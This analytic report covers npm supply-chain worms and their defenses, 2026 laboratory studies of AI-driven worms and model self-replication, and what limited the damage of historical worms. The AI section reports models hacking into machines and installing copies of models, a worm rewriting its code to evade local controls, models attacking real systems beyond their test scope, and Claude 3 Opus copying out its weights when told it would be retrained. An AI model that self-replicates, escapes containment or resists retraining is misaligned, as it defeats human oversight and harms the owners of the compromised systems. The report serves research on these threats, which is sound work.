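GitHub scans every new package version for malware, but a person confirms each detection before it acts. GitHub says a 1% false-alarm rate would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases a day. Moore and colleagues raised the same concern about automatic filters in 2003. Human review is still fast enough to help against this kind of worm, because people or build servers have to install each new copy.

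Canceling credentials went more slowly. Over 60% of the npm tokens leaked in the second wave still worked when Wiz checked about a week later. GitHub had planned to cancel all tokens of an older type on December 9, and Eriksen suspected that the attackers had timed their attack to beat that deadline. GitHub had wanted to make its changes gradually because canceling tokens also interrupts legitimate work.

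Some of the harm was beyond GitHub's control. Deleting a package does not remove the worm from machines that have already installed it or from companies' private copies. An automatic copying service had also carried one infected package into Maven, a registry for Java. Some companies used their own infected packages internally, so bringing a rebuilt system back online could restart the infection, according to IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026).

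Wiz estimated that the second wave had exposed thousands of critical secrets at hundreds of companies. Attackers can use each one until its owner replaces it, and replacing it does not recover data they have already copied. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) warned that attackers could save stolen tokens and start a new campaign weeks or months later.

### The successors of 2026

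Unit 42 attributes several of the new worms to a criminal group called TeamPCP. The first, in April, spread through a fake version of a password manager's command-line tool. Another began that month in four packages for SAP's business software. It stopped running on computers set to Russian, much as Conficker A had on computers with Ukrainian keyboards.

On May 11, attackers took over the automated build process of TanStack, a popular set of web development tools, and published 84 infected versions in six minutes. By the end of the day, Unit 42 had counted 373 infected versions of 169 npm packages, plus some in PyPI, the Python registry. On May 19, another wave brought 639 infected versions of 323 packages in about an hour.

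After the first wave, GitHub urged programmers to adopt trusted publishing, in which a build server receives a short-lived credential for each release instead of keeping a permanent token. In the TanStack attack, the hijacked build process obtained such a credential, and the infected packages carried genuine certificates showing where they were built. Unit 42 describes the TanStack attack as the first wave to start without a stolen credential, though Wiz reports that the November wave also began with a weakness in a build process.

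Somebody published the worm's source code on May 12, and others soon began copying it. On June 1, a version named Miasma infected at least 32 of Red Hat's packages through one employee's GitHub account.

The largest successor, ChainDrop, appeared in August. It began with the release process of keyv, a package with 154 million downloads a week, and led to 2,212 infected versions of 444 packages, according to *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026). TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* cites Aikido's much higher count. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that the infected packages normally had over two billion installs a month, but this measures their popularity, not the number of infections.

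The attackers' aims may be shifting from stealing credentials toward large-scale extortion. Akamai saw the May 11 attack as the first concrete sign of this shift and noted that the ransomware group Vect had announced a partnership with TeamPCP.

### Punishing victims for revoking credentials

The May 11 worm installed a background program that kept checking whether the stolen GitHub token still worked. If somebody had canceled the token, the program deleted the user's home directory. It stopped checking after 24 hours. A worm that infected the Tensorlake package on October 8 did the same, according to *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm* (Cross, 2026).

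Canceling stolen credentials is a central defense, and victims normally do it before cleaning their machines. With these worms, that order can destroy their files. Cleaning first is safer for the files but gives the thief more time to use the credentials. GitHub can cancel a token for everyone, but it can't tell whether the machine the token came from is clean.

In June, GitHub introduced a tool that lets companies cancel all of a user's credentials at once. GitHub's review of its recent changes describes its other new measures, which slow the spread without that risk. Publishers can require a person to approve each release, which would stop a worm from publishing with a stolen token alone, but this is optional. Nicholas Weaver, who had studied Slammer and Witty, called for such approval during the first wave. npm is also turning off setup scripts by default, and GitHub's automatic update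 service now waits three days before suggesting a new version. Kurmi reports that researchers detect most such attacks within 24 hours, so the delay should keep many projects from installing an infected version.

Attackers have kept adapting. In September, a worm infected npm and PyPI at the same time (Antipov, 2026, *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI*). It ran when somebody used the code instead of when they installed it, so turning off setup scripts would not stop it. Old code can also get through. The same month, a worm payload that researchers had already documented reappeared in four npm releases after 111 days (Woollacott, 2026, *Is Shai-Hulud back?*).

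### Errors, aims and removal compared

Central removal probably limited these worms more than defenders had limited most earlier ones, but nobody knows by what factor it reduced the damage. In November, the attackers' error left some infected packages without the worm file, which slowed the spread in the same hours that publishers and npm were deleting copies. The error may have given defenders time to act, as WannaCry's kill switch may have given them time to patch. Nobody has published what share of the infected packages lacked the worm.

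If coding errors had been the main limit, the later, improved versions should have infected far more packages than the early ones. ChainDrop infected 444 to about 1,300, compared with 492 to 796 in November, even though it started from packages that were far more popular. This fits the view that removal limits how many packages a worm infects, but GitHub had also added other defenses by then, and the number of packages is a poor measure of how many machines the worm reached.

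The attackers' aim limited the destruction of files. They could have deleted files on every infected machine after stealing its credentials and publishing new copies of the worm, and the second version already contained the code to do it. Removing the infected packages several hours later would not have restored those files. Attackers who want to use or sell stolen access have a reason to leave their victims' systems running, but a ransomware group would have less reason to.

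There is no reliable estimate of what the worms cost. Johansmeyer's list of costly incidents includes neither of the 2025 waves. But if a thief uses a cloud credential stolen in November to rob a company the following summer, the loss may be recorded as a separate break-in.

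## The AI-driven worms built in laboratories in 2026

Shai-Hulud's attackers had to write a new version whenever they wanted the worm to spread in a different way. In 2026, three research teams tested how much of this work an AI model could do, either by finding a way into each machine or by getting a model to run on it. All three used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company that offers a model only over the internet can refuse a worm's requests or close the account it uses, but a developer has no such control over a copy running on somebody else's machine.

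### The Toronto worm

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm built mainly at the University of Toronto and released on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. The network imitated a company's, with servers, workstations and connected devices running Linux or Windows. The researchers had planted at least one known weakness on each machine. Some were software flaws, including the one WannaCry and NotPetya exploited, and others were mistakes such as default passwords.

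The worm started with no information about the network or its weaknesses. It examined a machine for a likely weakness, tried an attack and revised its plan if the attack failed. Once it had administrator access, it installed a copy of itself, which looked for more machines. A supporting program divided this work into stages, kept notes and supplied technical information, because small models tend to repeat failed attacks and lose track of what they have found.

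The model dated from 2025 and ran on a single data-center GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI computing. Only five of the 33 machines counted as having one. Copies of the worm on the other machines sent their queries to a machine with a GPU.

In 15 runs of seven days each, the worm on average identified 31.3 weaknesses, took over 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. It reached five generations of copies on average and seven at most. Guan and colleagues write that it took over 73.8% of the network, but that figure is 23.1 divided by the 31.3 weaknesses. The worm took over 70% of the network's 33 machines. The Executive Brief's *Free AI models can now write worms that spread through enterprise networks* says the worm took about five days to copy itself to half of the network, which fits the paper's average of 20.4 machines after seven days.

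The Toronto worm identified the right weakness in 82% of attempts but took over the machine in only 44%. Faulty attack code caused two thirds of the failures at this stage. Code Red's first version had repeated one mistake on every machine it infected, but copies of the Toronto worm made different mistakes, so a later attempt could succeed where an earlier one had failed. If attempts had been independent, three attempts on a machine would have had an 82% chance of taking it over. But the worm still had not taken over about ten machines after a week, so some must have been much harder for this model than others.

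The worm sometimes rewrote parts of its own code to get around local security controls, though the researchers had not told it to improve that code. The researchers had put the barriers that contained the worm outside the virtual machines, where it could not change them. They also checked each machine directly, because a worm that can edit its own program can also produce false records.

### What the test network left out

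Real networks contain many machines with no weakness that such a worm could find, and it would have to spend time on those too. The test machines had no antivirus software or active firewall. Nobody tried to stop the worm or clean up after it, so the removal rate γ in the growth equation was zero. Guan and colleagues also deliberately left out features that would make the worm harder to detect.

The average number of infected machines at first rose roughly linearly rather than exponentially. But a worm that starts on one machine can double only about five times on a network of 33, and all the copies shared a fixed pool of GPUs that the researchers provided. The runs therefore do not give a doubling time that applies to larger networks.

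Because of the shared pool, the main runs also did not test whether the worm could set up its model on a stolen GPU. Guan and colleagues tested this separately, and the worm succeeded in about 69% of 32 attempts. They note that the worm may have spread faster in the main runs than it would for an attacker with only one GPU machine.

They argue that the worm changes the economics of attacks. Attackers used to choose between paying skilled people to study each target and releasing a worm that tried the same few methods everywhere. The Toronto worm uses its victims' computing power to adapt to each machine, so an extra infection costs the attacker nothing. They also argue that it makes patching less effective, because the worm can look for other flaws after one is closed.

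The experiment supports the point about patching for a whole network, since the worm entered different machines through many different weaknesses. It is weaker evidence about any single machine, because where the researchers had planted only one weakness, fixing it would probably have kept the worm out.

None of the planted flaws was a zero-day, but the researchers added three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The worm took full control of these machines in 41 of 67 attempts. For two of the flaws, a single document with public instructions for exploiting them was enough. The worm could therefore use new information without anyone rewriting it, though it did not have to discover any flaws itself. Companies often take months to install a patch, so most would still be vulnerable to such a worm days after a flaw became public.

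### Copying a model to another machine

A worm that gives each new copy its own model does not depend on a few machines with GPUs, but it has to install far more software. Earlier studies had examined self-copying separately from breaking into computers. In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models on the individual abilities that self-copying requires. The models succeeded at many of them, but the researchers found no credible threat of self-replication at the time. A team at Fudan University reported the same year that 11 of 32 AI systems copied themselves when prompted.

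The two results are compatible because the systems in the Fudan test did not have to break into anything. One of them succeeded 70% of the time when it had direct access to the target, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). In their own test, Air and colleagues, at Palisade Research, told each model to break into a named machine through a web application, find login details there and install a working copy of a model. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered questions.

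The table gives the results for the first of Air and colleagues' four target applications. Some models refused the task in many runs, and the paper's headline figures exclude those runs.

| Model | Success, excluding refusals | Success, counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 72% |
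| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B (open-weight) | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B (open-weight) | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 33% | 27% |

Success rose from 2 of 36 runs with Opus 4 to 29 of 36 with Opus 4.6. Chance can't explain a rise that large, even with so few runs. The improvement came in the steps after the break-in. Opus 4 already gained full control of this target in all 36 runs, and Opus 4.6 did so in 35. But Opus 4 copied the weights across in only eight runs and got the model working in two.

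The Claude and GPT models installed Qwen3.5-122B instead of copying themselves, because their own weights are on their developers' servers. Only the Qwen runs were self-replication in the full sense. The Claude and GPT scores show how well a strong model can break in and set up a weaker one, and Air and colleagues treat them as a rough guide to what open-weight models may soon do.

The small Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 both reached 33%, but with different supporting software. The Qwen model could hand the copying to a second agent, while GPT-5.4 had to do everything in one session. Air and colleagues also say that the Qwen model already matches GPT-5.4, but this comparison is a poor test of which model is more capable.

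Each target had one simple flaw and no defensive layers, and its login details were in a place where, according to Air and colleagues, real applications rarely store them. The prompt also named the target, so the models never had to search for one. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding machines that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with a suitable GPU.

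### Chains of copies

For a worm to keep spreading, its copies must be able to make further copies. Air and colleagues tested this by starting Qwen3.5-122B on a machine that an earlier run had set up and pointing it at a new target. The model succeeded in 19% of runs at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. At those rates, only about one chain in a thousand would get through all three steps if each copy had a single try.

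Given one prompt, the smaller Qwen3.6-27B completed a chain of copies from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, without human intervention. The researchers had set up the machines so that the same name always led to the next target. One completed chain shows that this is possible, but not how often it would work.

An outbreak requires each copy to make more than one new copy on average, rather than just one as in a chain. A copy that succeeds in 33% of its attempts could make several by trying repeatedly. At one attempt an hour, it would make about eight new copies in a day, provided it always had another equally weak target within reach.

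Air and colleagues report that each successful copy took 30 to 60 minutes. Code Red copied itself about as slowly early in its outbreak, but it also had to search for its victims.

### Worms on cheap household devices

In October 2026, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman warned in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models might be only months away from copying themselves between devices such as smart ovens and cheap Android TV boxes. Such a worm would not need data-center GPUs, and they think it would be hard to stop because there would be no central place to shut it off.

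The researchers tested parts of this separately. Nolan's *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (2026) reports that in one experiment they split a model with 26 billion parameters among 15 TV boxes that cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the whole model, but together the boxes could run it. 华尔街见闻's Chinese article *Claude团队又搞事* (2026) gives the speed as 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second and notes that the researchers had set up the boxes themselves.

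A worm that carries fixed instructions for installing a model could fail on unfamiliar hardware. Another test examined this problem, and a model with nine billion parameters got another small model running on eight of nine types of hardware.

The spreading test used eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. Only one of the open-weight models tested, the relatively large GLM-5.2, could complete every step, from finding the other machines to running a model on them. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. It installed a much smaller model, with eight billion parameters, rather than a copy of itself. Smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them.

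Copies could also learn from earlier ones. When small models left notes for their successors, the success rate for setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later generations. An ordinary worm doesn't improve from one generation to the next unless its author updates it.

Zhou and Freeman's forecast assumes that small models will keep improving as fast as they have so far, which would let them match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. Even then, the researchers expect the number of infected devices to double only every few days.

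Even doubling within days would be difficult for a worm running on the TV boxes. Together, 15 boxes produce 0.39 tokens a second, or about 100,000 in three days. To double in that time, the worm would have to take over 15 more boxes using fewer than 7,000 tokens on each. The Toronto worm reportedly queried its model hundreds of times for each target. A worm on TV boxes would therefore probably have to reuse an attack that had already worked on the same kind of box. It would then spread much like an ordinary worm, and blocking that one attack would slow it down until it found another.

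Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, called the spreading test "engineered to succeed". He pointed out that the researchers' software had launched the AI programs, the programs had been instructed to spread, and the target machines required no login. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) likewise describes the tests as simplified, with some security steps removed.

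Kurtzer is right that the test did not show a model breaking into anything. However, the lack of a login is more realistic for cheap TV boxes than for company servers. A botnet called Kimwolf infected more than two million devices, mostly cheap TV boxes and routers. Two million boxes in groups of 15 could run about 133,000 copies of the model. According to the Chinese article, the boxes' combined computing power would equal only about 40 high-end data-center GPUs.

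### Whether defenders would notice

Much of the skepticism about Palisade's results concerns the size of the models. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, experts said that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably attract attention, and that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos currently needs too much hardware to copy itself. They were more worried about people using AI to carry out attacks.

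Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes, whereas Slammer fit in a single packet. Transferring the model over a connection of 100 megabits a second would take more than two and a half hours.

Air and colleagues reply that large model transfers are routine wherever people run AI systems. This is a good answer for the machines they tested, because a worm that needs powerful GPUs will mostly find them in such places. The same transfer would stand out on an ordinary office network. They also cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intrusion, which is longer than any of the Toronto runs. But that median covers human attackers who were trying to hide, which the Toronto worm did not try to do.

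The Toronto design avoids most of the traffic because machines without a GPU receive only the worm's program. But those machines then depend on the ones that run the model. Guan and colleagues stress that there is no single point of failure, since a copy that loses contact with one GPU machine can use another. In a network with only five GPU machines, though, defenders could stop the other copies from planning attacks by disconnecting all five and blocking queries to machines outside the network. Nobody tried this in these runs, so how well it would have worked is unknown.

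David Lie, a Toronto professor who did not take part in the study, called it a "wake-up call" in Scientific American and said researchers should develop countermeasures quickly. Guan and colleagues suggest ways to detect such worms and to divide networks into isolated parts, as well as adapting the worm itself to find and fix weaknesses. According to Gizmodo, they also expect the worm to spread faster as models and hardware improve.

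### Break-ins outside the laboratory

AI models have already broken into real systems. Guan and colleagues cite an espionage campaign in which attackers used Anthropic's Claude for 80–90% of the work. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (July 2026) reported that models had attacked real systems because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a company that helped run its tests. According to the prompt, the models had no internet access. In fact they did, and they treated outside systems as part of the exercise. In a similar case at OpenAI, a model had exploited a zero-day vulnerability to reach the internet.

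These cases show that models can also break into systems that nobody prepared for them, so the experiments' use of weak targets is less reassuring. However, a worm must also install copies of itself that keep spreading, which these cases don't show.

The models in all three laboratory studies were told to spread, so the results measure their ability to do so, not their inclination. Air and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests. They also cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35–80% of trials, after researchers trained it on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. Inclination matters less if a person releases the worm, because that person can tell the model to spread.

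### Spread without damage

The three teams counted machines entered and models running, which only partly determine a worm's damage. The Toronto worm had administrator powers on about 23 machines, so it could have erased them. A real company's losses would depend on its backups, which machines it needs most and how soon its staff react. Test networks also leave out losses to a victim's customers, who bore most of NotPetya's measured cost.

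A destructive AI-driven worm would also face a new form of Witty's problem, because it needs some of its victims' machines to run its AI model as well as to spread. Wiping a machine with a GPU would slow every copy of the worm that relied on it. Wiping machines without one would reduce the worm's computing power less, but it would alert their owners. A worm that takes five days to reach half of a network would probably have to delay the destruction until it had finished spreading, which would give defenders those five days to find it.

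## What each limit was worth across the outbreaks

The table compares what limited the main outbreaks. A down arrow marks a factor that reduced the damage, and an up arrow marks one that increased it. The numbers are multipliers, so "↓ 10" means damage or infections would have been about ten times higher without that limit. "Large" means the effect was probably big but nobody has measured it.

| Outbreak | Aim | Errors | Chance | Earlier patching | Filtering and response | Evidence |
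|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris, 1988 | ↓ large | ↑ overload; ↓ missed some machines | Little known | None | ↓ most sites clean in two days | Good on code, poor on numbers |
| Code Red, 2001 | ↓ large | ↓ several hundred, for a week | ↓ 14 hours left before the stop date | ↓ about 1.3 in August | ↓ prevented the White House flood | Good on infections |
| Slammer, 2003 | ↓ large | About 1 | Little known | ↓ no figure | About 1 for infections; ↓ shorter disruption | Good on infections, none on motive |
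| Witty, 2004 | ↑ destroyed data | ↓ 1.1 at most | Little known | ↓ little | ↓ little | Good on infections, poor on motive |
| Conficker, 2008 | ↓ perhaps very large | Little known | Little known | ↓ about 3 | ↓ 5 to 20 in machines under control | Fair on control, poor on motive |
| Stuxnet, 2010 | ↓ large | ↑ spread beyond the plant | Little known | Little known | Little known | Good on code, poor on cost |
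| WannaCry, 2017 | ↑ encrypted files | ↓ about 10, from the kill switch | ↓ up to 6, from its early discovery | ↓ 3.5 at most | ↓ set off the kill switch | Fair |
| NotPetya, 2017 | ↓ 5 to 40, probably near the low end | ↑ about 17, from spread abroad | ↓ 1.1 to 1.3 | ↓ little inside networks | ↓ little | Fair on cost, poor on infections |
| Shai-Hulud, November 2025 | ↓ large | ↓ no figure | Little known | Not relevant | ↓ probably large | Fair on packages, none on cost |

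The numbers in a row can't meaningfully be multiplied together, because they measure different things and some overlap. Code Red's "several hundred" applies to infections during one week, Conficker's 5 to 20 to machines its operators could command, and NotPetya's 5 to 40 to damage in dollars. The table lists WannaCry's kill switch as an error, but a defender had to activate it, so the tenfold reduction was partly due to the defensive response.

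Coding errors had some of the largest measured effects, partly because they are easier to measure than motives. Code Red was released in versions with and without its faulty seed, so their spread could be compared, and Kryptos Logic could count the machines that contacted WannaCry's domain. There is no version of Slammer written with a different aim to compare with the original, so the effect of an attacker's aim is mostly a guess, even where it was probably the biggest limit.

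Coding errors also sometimes increased damage and sometimes reduced it, while patching before an outbreak only reduced it. NotPetya's multiplier of 17 is its total measured cost divided by the $560 million that Ukraine reportedly lost. If that official figure is too low, the worm's spread abroad multiplied the damage by less than 17.

None of the columns covers the limit that mattered most for Witty, which was that few people used the software it attacked.

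### Payloads and motives

Halstead and Righetti sorted the 17 worms on Johansmeyer's list of costly incidents by payload and motive. They classify only four as damaging data: ILOVEYOU, SirCam, WannaCry and NotPetya. ILOVEYOU, an email worm released in 2000, infected about 50 million machines and corrupted documents on them. A later version wiped whole disks.

The count could reasonably be three, because a bug stopped at least part of SirCam's destructive code from working. It could also be five, because Klez, which was not counted, contained code to erase files after a delay. The list does not include Witty.

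Five of the 17 worms used an elite exploit, but only two of those, WannaCry and NotPetya, damaged data. The people behind the other three, Nimda, Sasser and Conficker, had full control of between half a million and ten million machines each and could have wiped them. They chose not to, which is some of the best evidence that attackers' aims limited the damage.

Halstead and Righetti's tally of motives is less certain. Some worms appear in more than one row because their motive is disputed.

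| Apparent aim | Fairly clear | Possible |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 4 | 2 |
| Damage to a particular target | 2 | 2 |
| Widespread destruction | 0 | 4 |
| Proof of hacking skill | 0 | 2 |
| Unknown | 5 | – |

About a quarter of the worms were clearly written for profit, about a quarter may have been attempts at widespread destruction, and the motives for about 30% are unknown. There are so few worms that reclassifying one changes a category's share by almost six percentage points.

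The four worms that may have been meant for widespread destruction were Melissa, ILOVEYOU, Code Red and Sasser. Only ILOVEYOU damaged data, and its author apparently wanted to prove his skill. If the creators of the other three wanted to destroy as much as possible, they left out the obvious method, which was to damage data. They more likely wanted disruption or attention.

Halstead and Righetti argue that the five worms with unknown motives were probably not written for profit, because they had no obvious way to make money. They conclude that the worms' writers wanted either destruction or a reputation. This is plausible for Slammer but less so for Nimda and Swen. Nimda gave attackers extra powers on infected machines, and Swen disabled antivirus software and firewalls. Both could have prepared machines for a later crime that never took place or was never traced back to the worm.

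### Why most worms left data alone

A worm's author might leave out a destructive payload because he decided against doing damage, did not care about it, or could not write the code. Lack of skill is the least convincing explanation. Witty fitted its code for overwriting disks, along with everything else it did, into 474 bytes. ILOVEYOU took an estimated two person-weeks to write and still destroyed documents around the world. The idea was also public by 2002, when Staniford and colleagues warned that an attacker who controlled vast numbers of machines could corrupt large amounts of data.

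Lack of skill explains some failed payloads, such as SirCam's. A payload that works reliably on many kinds of machine is also harder to write than one that works on the author's own computer. But Sasser's author was probably skilled enough to make it delete files.

Restraint is hard to prove without evidence that a worm's author thought about the harm and limited it. The clearest evidence of this kind is Stuxnet's check for particular industrial equipment. Morris's code is weaker evidence because it shows what he left out but not why. Melissa's author claimed that the damage was accidental and that he had not designed the worm to do as much damage as possible. He had an obvious reason to say so after his arrest, and Halstead and Righetti are unsure whether to believe him.

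Indifference to victims probably explains most of the other cases. An author who wanted fame could get it from the spread alone, and one who wanted to send spam needed his victims' computers to keep working. Neither had much reason to erase files, even if he didn't care about the victims. Disabling security software, as Klez and Swen did, is hard to describe as restraint, because it left machines open to other attackers.

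A worm author who has decided against doing harm is more dependable than one who has never thought about it, because the second might add a wiper on a whim. But someone else can change the payload in either case.

Destructive worms may also be rare on the list because victims notice them sooner and remove them before they spread far. This can't be the whole explanation, because ILOVEYOU corrupted files and still infected more machines than nearly any other worm on the list.

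### Why early damage figures are unreliable

The published damage figures for worms before 2009 are too poor to convert all these multipliers into dollars. Estimates of SoBig's damage in the testimony and documents from a single US congressional hearing in November 2003 ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. Johansmeyer lists $65 billion for SoBig and $67 billion for MyDoom. Where sources disagree, he takes the higher figure, because he wants to show that cyber risk is lower than many people think even on high estimates. That is reasonable for his argument, but it makes his list a bad guide to what any one worm cost.

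MyDoom infected about 500,000 machines, so $67 billion in damage would mean $134,000 per machine. That is about eight times Halstead and Righetti's per-machine estimate for NotPetya, which destroyed the contents of its victims' disks. MyDoom slowed machines down and used them to attack a few companies' websites. The infection count could be too low, but only a very large undercount would make the damage figure believable.

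Many of the highest early figures came from mi2g, a security firm that kept its method secret. According to its data, annual damage from major attacks grew 46-fold between 1999 and 2003. The Computer Security Institute and the FBI surveyed hundreds of American organizations and found that losses grew only 1.6-fold over the same period. Halstead and Righetti applied the survey's growth rate to the 1999 total on Johansmeyer's list and got about $4 billion for 2003, instead of $120 billion.

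The survey has its own problems because organizations measured their losses in different ways and did not report every attack. The 1999 starting point may also be too high, because the list's figure for Melissa's damage is many times the FBI's. Even so, Halstead and Righetti say they would not be surprised if the early estimates were at least ten times too high.

The popular figures for 2017 are not much better documented. News reports attributed two estimates of WannaCry's damage, $4 billion and $8 billion, to the same insurance analytics company, but Halstead and Righetti could not find the original calculation. The usual $10 billion figure for NotPetya came from Tom Bossert, a former White House adviser, who published no calculation. It happens to agree with the estimate based on Crosignani and colleagues' study of company losses, which does explain its method.

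### How much damage was possible

Weaver and Paxson estimated in 2004 that a worm with a highly destructive payload could cause $50 billion or more (nearly $90 billion in today's dollars) in damage if it attacked widely used Windows services. Their simple model counted only direct damage in the United States.

The most detailed estimate is CyRiM's *Bashe attack* (2019), a set of scenarios that researchers at the University of Cambridge developed with the insurance market Lloyd's of London and other partners. In the scenarios, an employee opens an infected email, and the worm encrypts files across the company's network and forwards itself to everyone in the victims' address books. It encrypts 30 million devices within 24 hours, according to Nanyang Technological University's *CyRiM Bashe Attack Report, January 2019* (2019). The three scenarios differ mainly in how many devices run a system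 the worm can attack.

| | S1 | S2 | X1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices with a vulnerable system | 43% | 97% | 97% |
| Companies infected | 250,000 | 501,000 | 613,000 |
| Worm also deletes backups | No | No | Yes |
| Direct losses | $59 billion | $110 billion | $133 billion |
| Indirect losses | $26 billion | $49 billion | $60 billion |
| Total losses | $85 billion | $159 billion | $193 billion |

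The researchers scored each industry on its past infections and its defenses to decide how many companies the worm would infect. They assumed that a typical infected company would lose about 15% of its computers. They allowed $350 to clean each infected device, and added lost revenue and a small amount for ransoms. They estimated other businesses' losses from data on trade between industries.

Much of this rests on expert judgment. In Lloyd's *Global ransomware attack could cost businesses almost $200bn, new study finds*, the project's leader, Shaun Wang, said a lack of data had made such losses hard to quantify. CyRiM calls the scenarios a stress test and "not a prediction".

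Some of the assumptions look too mild. The researchers capped infections at roughly 40% of a company's computers, but WannaCry reportedly infected 90% of those at the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica. They also put indirect losses at less than half of direct losses, whereas Crosignani and colleagues found that NotPetya cost its victims' customers four times as much as it cost the victims. With that ratio, the mildest scenario would cost nearly $300 billion instead of $85 billion. That figure is probably too high, because a worldwide worm would hit many of the customers directly, and some losses would be counted twice.

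Halstead and Righetti estimated the damage from worst-case versions of the 2017 worms by projecting WannaCry's growth without its kill switch and scaling up NotPetya's effect on Ukraine to the whole world. Their estimates ranged from $6 billion to more than $3 trillion. They then made two rough adjustments, judging totals above $200 billion less plausible because defenders would respond, and totals above $100 billion less plausible because damage would rise more slowly than infections.

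They also relied on CyRiM's scenarios to settle on about $100 billion, reading them as suggesting that damage could approach that figure but not go much higher. They consider the $85 billion scenario the closest match, because WannaCry could attack only about 20% of the world's computers, though the other two scenarios are well above $100 billion. For a worm released today, they use a range of $10 billion to $150 billion.

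The three estimates are therefore less independent than their similar totals suggest. Halstead and Righetti used CyRiM's results to judge their own. They also took their figure of 400 million computers with older versions of Windows from a book co-written by Andrew Coburn, who was on the team that wrote the scenarios. Weaver and Paxson's figure came much earlier, but it covers only one country and leaves out indirect losses.

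The estimates differ more in their inputs than in their totals. The $85 billion scenario has 30 million infected devices, at a cost of about $2,800 each. Halstead and Righetti estimated $17,000 per device for NotPetya, and at that rate the same number of infections would cost $510 billion. If the damage without any of the limits would have been roughly $100 billion, the limits together reduced NotPetya's damage by a factor of about 10 and WannaCry's by a factor of 25 to 100.

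### The case that aim and accident mattered most

Once an outbreak had begun, the attackers' choices and mistakes usually affected the damage more than defenders did. Slammer and Witty had almost run out of targets before anyone could respond. The attackers themselves gave NotPetya its narrow design and put the kill switch in WannaCry.

Conficker gives a rough idea of how much damage an attacker's aim can prevent. In April 2009 its operators could still reach about a million machines, which they used for spam and fake antivirus software. Wiping those machines would have cost about $3 billion at CyRiM's rate per device, or $17 billion at NotPetya's. Both rates may be too high for home computers in 2009, but even a tenth of the lower figure would be $280 million.

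Defenders had no comparable way to reduce the harm on a machine once a worm controlled it. They could remove the worm, but that would not restore erased files. Good backups would have made a destructive payload much less harmful by letting defenders recover those files.

Conficker and Shai-Hulud were exceptions. The Conficker Working Group took most of the botnet out of its operators' control, and removing infected packages probably limited Shai-Hulud. In both cases the defenders had hours or weeks to act and could use a central point of control, such as the domain name system or a package registry.

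### The case that earlier defense mattered most

Defense protected many machines before a worm appeared, so looking only at outbreaks misses most of what it achieved. Patching protected most Windows computers from Conficker's main exploit, and at most about one in 750 accepted the kind of connection WannaCry needed to get in from the internet. This protection didn't depend on the attacker's aims, since a firewall blocks a worm that erases disks just as well as one that only spreads.

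The table's patching multipliers probably understate the value of defense as a whole. Each one covers a single patch in an outbreak that defense had failed to prevent, so they leave out whatever defense contributed to the fall in the number of large worms after 2004.

The outbreaks also provide little evidence about what happens without patches. Code Red, Slammer, Witty, Conficker, WannaCry and NotPetya all attacked flaws that the software's maker had already fixed. Patching therefore had some chance to reduce the number of victims each time, though it sometimes did little, as with Witty.

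### Where the two explanations conflict

For the most part, earlier defense limited how many machines a worm could infect, and the attacker's aim limited how much damage it did to each one. Suppose patching halved the number of infections and a destructive payload would have made each infection ten times as damaging. Without patching and with that payload, the total damage would have been 20 times as high. There is no need to decide which limit mattered more, because their effects multiply.

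The arguments conflict over WannaCry, because the kill switch might have come too late if patching had not slowed the worm. If so, the tenfold reduction depended partly on people who had patched weeks earlier. But they could not have known that the worm would contain a kill switch, and without one their patches would only have delayed infections elsewhere.

They also conflict when attackers held back because of defense, as Conficker's operators may have done. The table lists this restraint as an effect of the attackers' aim, but that aim might have been different without the defensive response.

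The most important disagreement is over how much damage an attacker could do if he wanted to destroy as much as possible. He could do far more than any worm so far if attackers' modest aims were the main limit on past damage, but he would still have trouble reaching enough machines if defense was the main limit. Witty and NotPetya give some support to the more worrying view. Witty destroyed data on most of the machines it could infect, and NotPetya infected 90% of one bank's computers even though the patch had been out for 15 weeks. But only about 12,000 machines were vulnerable to Witty, and NotPetya's makers did not try to reach the whole world.

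A better test of defenses would be a data-damaging worm that spread worldwide and did not stop itself. ILOVEYOU was one, but it came before good mail filters and automatic patching. WannaCry could have been another, but its kill switch cut the outbreak short within hours.

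## Which limits a capable, goal-directed AI replicator would remove

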